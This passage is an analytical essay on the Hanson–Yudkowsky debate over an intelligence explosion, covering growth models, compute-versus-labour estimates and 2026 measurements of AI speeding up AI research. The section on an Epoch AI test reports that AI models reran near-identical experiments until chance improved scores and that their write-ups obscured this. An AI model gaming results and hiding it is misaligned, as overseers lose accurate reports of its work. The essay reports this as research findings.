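Yudkowsky then asked how many new assumptions it took to turn a standard model into an unvetted one. Hanson had added machine workers to an old equation, and Yudkowsky asked whether his own model would be just as good if he added faster researchers to an old equation, with no more new assumptions than Hanson had made. He suspected that people would notice a model was unvetted only when they disliked its conclusion, and he asked Hanson to state his criterion "aloud for all to hear".

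Hanson answered that vetting is a matter of degree, and so is the distance between a new application and the cases on which researchers tested a concept. He wanted people's confidence to depend on how well vetted their ideas were, but he did not rule out using unvetted ideas.

This is sensible advice, but it no longer rules out Yudkowsky's model. The reader only has to discount the model by some unstated amount. Hanson's paper deserves a discount too, because nobody had observed an economy with machine workers. He could still argue that his discount should be smaller, because everything in the paper except the machine workers was standard.

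Hanson kept making this criticism for years, and in the later post *Vet Abstractions* he called it his main criticism of discussions of AI risk. He suggested some ways to vet an abstraction, such as trying it on many examples and checking it against related abstractions on the same topics, but wrote that "there is no general answer". A reader objected that respected communities of learned people ran medicine before the twentieth century and got most of it wrong. The reader thought that only something checkable from outside the community, such as an experiment or a proof, can vet an abstraction. The objection is a fair warning against counting the years and researchers behind a theory, as Hanson had done in 2008.

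### Faster researchers or more of them

Hanson also defended how he had modelled labour. The simplest economic models use a single quantity of labour, which combines the number of workers with their hours, training and speed of thought. A model that tracks only speed of thought implicitly holds the rest constant. On this view, his paper had allowed for faster minds, since a machine that thinks twice as fast can count as two workers.

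Yudkowsky replied that speed and number are not interchangeable. Nine women can't have a baby in one month, and a hundred times as many people don't achieve as much as the original group would in a hundred times as long. He called this "a thoroughly vetted truth in the field of software management", borrowing the word "vetted" from Hanson. Scientists build each generation of ideas on the best of the previous one. More scientists may find better ideas in each generation, but the generations still have to follow one another.

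He then offered a lower bound on the research speedup. If new chips are a hundred times as fast, their owner can run the same researchers a hundred times as fast, a hundred times as many researchers, or any mixture, and will choose whichever gives the fastest progress. Since the first option speeds research up a hundredfold, the best option must speed it up at least that much.

The formula in Hanson's paper gives a very different figure. Multiplying labour by 100, with capital and technology unchanged, multiplies output by only 100^0.25, or about 3.2. Most of this difference arises because Hanson's extra workers have to share the existing factories and laboratories, whereas Yudkowsky's bound holds only if everything that research depends on speeds up along with the thinking.

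The bound fails where research has to wait for an experiment or a new factory. If a tenth of a project's time is waiting that faster chips can't shorten, researchers who think a hundred times as fast will finish it only about nine times as fast. If the waiting is a hundredth of the time, they will finish about fifty times as fast. Better machines might reduce the waiting, but someone has to build them first.

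Yudkowsky showed that he knew this the following day. In "Sustained Strong Recursion" he wrote out the simple model he had mentioned in the comments. If y is the total time that researchers have experienced, and chips improve exponentially with that time, then

dy/dt = eʸ, which gives y = −ln(C − t)

and y becomes infinite at a finite date C. To get this result, Yudkowsky assumed that robotics would supply the researchers with equally fast hands and senses and that chips would not reach physical limits. He called the scenario "not the tiniest bit realistic" and said that it left out the more important prospect of smarter minds. Its purpose was to show what changes when researchers run on their own products. A ten-year stagnation in chip design, for example, would last ten years for the researchers but under four days for everyone else if they were thinking a thousand times as fast. Hanson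 objected that the model was "extremely stark" and lacked the usual items in even the simplest growth models.

By 2013 Yudkowsky had become more explicit about the delays. He expected that fast researchers whose tools improved at the old pace would soon be waiting for clumsy robotic hands. Astronomers who thought twice as fast might make no faster progress because they would still have to wait for telescope time, while mathematicians would hardly have to wait at all. He also argued that most laboratories close at night so that people can sleep, which suggests that human time limits most research more than equipment does. This is good evidence about research at human speed, but after a hundredfold speed-up the equipment could easily become the limit. Yudkowsky granted that building faster equipment takes time.

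The bound also requires chips that can run one mind faster. A chip that does more calculations in parallel may run more minds without speeding any of them up. In 2008 Yudkowsky assumed that the brain does so much in parallel that such chips would still speed up a single mind, at least at first.

One commenter sided with Hanson, observing that nine women can have nine babies in nine months, and that for most purposes people want many things done at once. I think this explains much of the disagreement, because Hanson's paper is about total output, which depends heavily on the number of workers, while Yudkowsky was asking when the next generation of chips would arrive.

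Hanson eventually conceded that a model could reasonably give research its own function for how the quantity of labour depends on workers' speed, which was close to what Yudkowsky had been asking for. Another commenter thought that emulated brains should increase productivity enormously. Hanson replied that he had never ruled this out in a model built from well-vetted abstractions, and his own learning-by-doing variation already produced that result.

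Hanson made a related point after reading a draft of *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. He wrote that leaving faster or better minds out of a formal model did not mean he thought their effects were negligible, since any model must neglect important factors. Yudkowsky agreed but said that these omissions all pushed the forecast towards slower growth. That is true of the omissions he listed, but his own model of chip researchers left out delays, and leaving out delays pushes a forecast towards faster growth.

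### "Beware Hockey-Stick Plans"

In *Hard Takeoff* Yudkowsky had argued that an AI working on itself would either run out of improvements or improve explosively, because steady growth would require diminishing returns of exactly the right strength. In a comment he reduced this to "flatline or FOOM" and suggested that, put this way, the prediction was not so radical. Hanson quoted the comment at the top of his post.

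A hockey-stick forecast stays nearly flat and then shoots upward, as sales did in the business plans of many dot-com companies. Hanson imagined a firm that defends such a forecast by studying many models of demand for its product. In almost all of them, investors either lose most of their million dollars (the slow class) or soon have billions (the fast class). The firm concludes that it is a great investment even if the chance of the fast class is only 0.1%.

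Hanson wrote that the flaw is that very few million-dollar investments have ever returned billions. Nations and species can also have complicated dynamics, yet few grow a thousandfold or accelerate for long. He added that the silent universe suggests explosive growth is rare. The silence is weak evidence, because it might only mean that few planets produce anyone able to build an AI.

The parody does expose a real gap. Sorting models into two classes says nothing about how probable either class is, and Yudkowsky should have been the first to agree, given what he had written about underconstraint that same day. But he had claimed something more specific than that explosive models exist. He thought the range of conditions for steady growth was very narrow, and this can be checked in a simple case. Let an AI's ability y grow according to

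dy/dt = yᵖ

If p is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If p is larger, y becomes infinite in finite time. If p is smaller, y keeps growing, but by a smaller percentage each year. Only one value gives a perfect exponential, as Yudkowsky said, but there is more room for roughly steady growth between "flatline" and "foom" than the slogan suggests. If p = 1.05, for example, the percentage growth rate rises by only about 41% while y grows a thousandfold, which would look fairly steady to anyone living through it.

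Hanson also wrote that Yudkowsky seemed impressed by how many ways he could think of in which AI growth might be "recursive", with one kind of growth making other kinds easier. Hanson argued that standard growth theory is full of such cases, none of which had caused an explosion by itself. For example, a larger population has more people to invent things, and cheaper transport lets industries serve larger regions at lower cost.

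Hanson acknowledged that human history as a whole had accelerated, and called this the strongest evidence that growth can accelerate for more than a short while. As in his growth-mode forecast, he expected the next acceleration to be a sudden, worldwide jump. But he allowed that the jump could be local if barriers to sharing information turned out to be more like the one between humans and chimpanzees than like those around early farming and industry. This gave Yudkowsky substantial room to defend a local jump, since he had argued the day before that AIs built on different designs would have great trouble sharing what they learned.

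In the comments Yudkowsky agreed that the vast majority of AIs would not take off. But he pointed out that some companies do achieve hockey-stick growth, so no universal law of diminishing returns can rule it out, however many dot-com firms made foolish claims. He also thought that many of the diminishing returns in human economies came from bad incentives, the difficulty of running large organisations, and taxes or regulation, problems that a single mind would not have. He asked what argument there was for more fundamental diminishing returns.

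Hanson replied that people make the easiest improvements first, so later ones are harder to find, and that this applies to a single mind as much as to an economy. He also said he had never denied that things sometimes explode. His claim was that "the mere ability to find models wherein an explosion happens" is little evidence that one will. Yudkowsky's examples of successful companies don't count against that claim, since they show only that explosive growth is possible.

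The two then tried to define recursion. Yudkowsky defined it as a new loop in which the end of a chain of improvements feeds back into the design of whatever does the improving, as when minds, instead of evolution, make minds. Hanson replied that transport has such a loop too, because better transport allows a more specialised economy, which includes specialists who improve transport.

Yudkowsky replied in "Sustained Strong Recursion" that the strength of the loop matters. Somebody who earns $100,000 a year and buys a single bond paying $500 a year will then earn $100,500 a year, and their total earnings will still grow linearly, but if they keep reinvesting most of the interest, the growth is exponential. He guessed that giving Intel's engineers computers from ten years in the future would shorten a doubling of chip performance from eighteen months to perhaps seventeen, which is a weak loop.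 But if the engineers themselves ran on chips six doublings ahead, they would work 64 times as fast.

Hanson said he did not know where Yudkowsky drew the line between a "tremendous" effect and a "fractional" one, and he doubted that a definition from a very simple model would carry over to realistic ones. Neither man had any measurement of how strong the loop would be in an AI.

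## The 2013 book and later tests of the disputed models

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute published the debate in 2013 as a book of 62 chapters. "Underconstrained Abstractions" is chapter 38, between Yudkowsky's "Permitted Possibilities and Locality" and Hanson's "Beware Hockey-Stick Plans". Carl Shulman and James Miller contributed guest posts. The last part contains a transcript of the 2011 stage debate, Kaj Sotala's summary of the whole argument and a long technical report by Yudkowsky.

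The 2013 book includes only Hanson's and Yudkowsky's own comments, often shortened, with links to the original pages. It omits another commenter's objection about Moravec's date, so readers aren't warned that one of the post's examples is doubtful. Ellipses also replace Hanson's remarks that vetting is a matter of degree and that productivity could soar in a model built from vetted concepts. Without these remarks, he seems more rigid than he was in the original thread.

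### Writing down the curves

The post ended by asking what other tricks a forecaster might use when the past fits several concepts. Yudkowsky came closest to an answer in his technical report, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. He proposed that each side write down a curve for the returns on "cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much more intelligence an AI gains by using its intelligence to improve itself. Each side would then state which curves it thinks history has refuted.

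He introduced the idea with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Its behaviour depended on a number k, the average number of neutrons that result from each neutron by way of the fissions it causes. Below 1 the reaction dies out, and above 1 it grows exponentially. Yudkowsky used k as a metaphor for three views of AI:

- **Fizzle (k below 1).** Each equal gain in performance takes exponentially more computing. If an AI puts in work w and gets back log(w), reinvesting the return is almost useless. A million units of work would return about 13.8 units, and adding those to the million would raise the return by about 0.00001.
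- **Combustion (k slightly above 1).** AIs join a world economy that already grows by reinvesting its gains, and growth speeds up for everyone.
- **Explosion (k well above 1).** An AI improves its own software and takes over more hardware so quickly that it need not wait for new chip factories.

Yudkowsky attributed the combustion view roughly to Hanson, but noted that Hanson had not confirmed this. The match is loose, because in Yudkowsky's version growth speeds up gradually as AIs become cheaper, whereas Hanson expected a sudden worldwide jump.

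The proposal was an advance on the 2008 arguments because a written curve, unlike a loose story about recursion, can fail a test. It also moved Yudkowsky closer to what Hanson had been asking for. But it doesn't remove underconstraint, because several curves may pass the test.

The reactor shows how much can depend on a detail that is missing from the overall record. Fermi's pile had a k of 1.0006 and doubled its output every two minutes, which was that slow only because about 0.6% of the neutrons came out late. Had k been 1.0006 without those late neutrons, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second. Fermi could foresee the difference because he understood uranium atoms, but somebody who knew only the graph of past output could not have. Yudkowsky admitted that nobody understands minds nearly as well. Hanson could fairly have used the same example, since Fermi was applying physics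 that others had tested on small samples.

### Other curves through the same history

Hanson's own technical paper had already shown that the growth modes were underconstrained, because its two functions fitted the record about equally well but gave very different forecasts.

In 2020 David Roodman, an economist then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, fitted a curve with no separate modes at all to estimates of world output since 10,000 BC. In his model the growth rate rises with the size of the economy, and random shocks push it up or down. Without the shocks, a curve of this kind is

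dy/dt = a y^(1+b)

where y is output and b is above zero. Each doubling then takes a fixed fraction of the time the last one took. If b were 0.5, the fraction would be about 71%, and an economy whose next doubling took 15 years would complete every later doubling within about 51 years. Roodman's median date for infinite output was 2047. Since output can't be infinite, he did not take the date literally.

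Hanson and Roodman both expected explosive growth this century. Hanson forecast an abrupt change to a new steady growth rate, while on Roodman's curve the doubling time keeps shrinking.

Recent growth is a problem for both models. The world economy has grown more slowly since the early 1970s than in the decades before. Roodman's curve alone implies that growth speeds up, although the shocks in his model allow for a long slow period. In Hanson's preferred fit, the doubling time was still falling towards 6.3 years, but recent growth of around 3% a year means a doubling time of over twenty years.

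Also in 2020, Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, argued that many estimates for ancient times are little better than guesses, so they can't show whether growth was already accelerating before the modern era. The better figures for recent centuries show a large rise in growth around the industrial revolution. That rise could be one of Hanson's transitions, part of Roodman's curve or a single event with no successor. Garfinkel's reading offers no forecast, and it is probably the safest of the three.

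### Can AI labour replace computing power?

In the comment thread, Yudkowsky and Hanson argued about what happens when researchers speed up but their equipment does not. In AI research, the scarce equipment is mostly computing power for experiments, and economists have begun to estimate how far extra labour can make up for a shortage of computing power.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They used the same family of formulas, constant elasticity of substitution, with which Hanson had joined his growth modes. The elasticity σ measures how easily one input replaces another. Above 1, labour and computing are substitutes, and a large enough AI workforce could keep speeding up research on a fixed stock of chips. Below 1 they are complements, and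 the shortage of chips eventually holds everything back. A firm's purchases reveal σ through the equation

ln(K/H) = constant + σ ln(w/r)

where K is research computing, H is staff, w is the wage and r is the price of computing. If firms buy much more computing per employee as it gets cheaper relative to wages, σ is high.

This model gave a σ of 2.58, so the inputs are strong substitutes. Whitfill and Wu then assumed instead that researchers need experiments nearly as large as the biggest current models. Such experiments become more expensive as models grow, even though each calculation gets cheaper. With this assumption, the same 27 observations gave a σ of −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the theory, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without more experiments.

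The two models gave opposite answers from one set of data, which is almost exactly the underconstraint Yudkowsky described. Neither estimate is strong. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for each firm's research computing, so they set it at one third of training computing for every firm and year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. The experiments model holds training computing fixed. This also fixes research computing, because it is a fixed share of training computing, so the estimate depends only on whether headcounts responded to prices. If the model with a σ of 2.58 were right, adding training computing to the equation should not have changed the answer, but it did. That model's σ also fell to 0.89, just below the dividing line, when Whitfill and Wu calculated computing prices differently, though they described the results as similar.

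Whitfill and Wu wanted to run randomised trials next. Ho and Whitfill, writing for the research group Epoch AI, also argued that the debate rests on less reliable data than most people realise, and that experiments are the best way to improve it. Running experiments is close to Hanson's advice to test near, and it avoids the problem that wages, chips and models all grew together in the historical data.

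Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objected to treating labour as a single quantity, an assumption Hanson had defended in the comments. If labour were a single quantity, enough first-year computer science students could outdo the best AI researcher in the world. Tadepalli instead separated capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of work a given stock of chips yields on those tasks. With chips and human staff fixed, progress accelerates indefinitely only if the returns to research on capability and on efficiency both exceed 1.

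| | Estimated return | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 |
| Efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

An explosion occurred in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. The main uncertainty was the rate of efficiency progress, for which published estimates differ by a factor of ten. No explosion occurred in the simulations where efficiency progress was in the slowest fifth, but one occurred in 85% of those where it was in the fastest fifth.

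Even under the central estimate, the explosion would be gradual at first. A return of 1.07 means each 1% added to accumulated research eventually raises the growth rate by 0.07%, so a thousandfold increase would raise it by about 62%. Tadepalli's model also leaves out the computing power that experiments need, and Whitfill and Wu's two answers depended on that bottleneck.

### Watching AI do the research

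By late 2026 researchers could also observe AI systems doing AI research. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, reported a test by Epoch AI in which two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, each had 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous assessment, and 15% after adjusting for how much it slowed training. Even this gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5 achieved no improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced better scores, and their write-ups obscured this. Newer models that had probably seen the human paper during training still failed to fully match the human method.

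The test covers only one invention, but it directly measures whether an AI can carry a research project from idea to result. Those models could not, though Owen and Bye added that recent models do far better than models from a year earlier would have.

An AI can still speed up research without completing projects alone. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, studied Anthropic for eleven weeks for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and METR tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the current acceleration. The speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and it fell to 1.4 times when the analysis included other companies' models.

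Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimated what it would take to double the pace of AI progress. Some progress comes from bigger training runs, so software would have to improve two to three times as fast. Software research needs both labour and experiments. Cotra assumed that the two matter equally and that σ is 1, which makes the required speed-up in labour the square of the speed-up in software, or four to nine times. She raised this to about ten because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally reported a figure of about twelve.

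The result depends heavily on the assumed σ. Before the adjustment for harder ideas, Whitfill and Wu's 2.58 and the same equal weights would require labour to speed up only about three to six times. With a σ of 0.5, even unlimited labour could at most double the rate of software progress. With a σ of zero, AI labour could not have sped it up at all unless experiments also became more plentiful. METR's finding is therefore evidence against the most pessimistic reading of the experiments model, and METR was confident that faster growth in training computing did not explain the acceleration.

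Vetting in Hanson's sense requires other people to see the data, but outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR wrote that much of the redacted material had "multiple plausible interpretations".

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, nevertheless changed its forecasts sharply. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimated from METR's figures that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive model-based forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. The authors now all thought a "superhuman AI researcher" would likely arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They defined this as AI so good that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than have the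 best human researchers and no AI. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

They used several methods, which gave different dates:

| Basis of the forecast | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Their full model, restricted to runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| AI's skill at choosing research directions | July or September 2027 |
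| Speed-up in software research per point on an AI capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | late 2027 |
| Staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | mid-2028 |

The dates span well over a year, although all the methods start from much the same recent evidence. Restricting the full model further, to runs with only a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026, pushed its date later. All the methods give a near date, an agreement that the curves of world output never provided. But the group's model had just failed badly on a forecast three months ahead, and Lifland and colleagues reached no firm conclusion about why. That failure is a good reason to treat the new dates as tentative, even though the old model erred by being too slow.

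These measurements support Yudkowsky's view that AI research can feed back into itself strongly enough to matter. They don't yet support a local takeoff, because none of them measures whether one company is leaving the others behind. A firm with thousands of employees and vast data centres is also very different from the basement AI that Hanson had doubted.

### What the two men said later

Hanson maintained his criticism and broadened it in *Vet Abstractions*, where he argued that educated people trust abstract reasoning too much because they gain status for handling abstractions fluently and much less for noticing when abstractions fail. He thought informal communities such as the "rationalists", among whom Yudkowsky is prominent, were unusually fond of abstraction and tested their concepts less than academics do. His argument may explain why weak ideas spread, but it can't show that a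 particular idea is weak.

Hanson remained sceptical of foom. In a 2023 post, "AI Risk, Again", he objected that the scenario requires many unlikely assumptions to all be true, including that one system finds a far better way of improving itself than anyone had before, and that its owners fail to notice in time. Yudkowsky would answer, as he had in 2008, that a forecaster can make almost any event look improbable by listing enough steps.

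Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, raised a more pointed objection in a 2021 discussion with Yudkowsky. He argued that Yudkowsky had relied too heavily on one clean abstraction, recursive self-improvement, and had given too little weight to messier routes to powerful AI. Yudkowsky himself had warned against this in "Underconstrained Abstractions".

Yudkowsky replied that events had gone further in his direction than he had argued. Deep learning, in which large networks learn from data instead of following hand-written rules, had generalised sooner than he had told Hanson to expect, and without any AI first redesigning itself. This is a fair point against Hanson, who in 2008 had praised Cyc, a project to enter common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand. But it gives little support to the forecast of a hard takeoff, because if general ability came without self-improvement, its arrival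 did not test how strong self-improvement would be.
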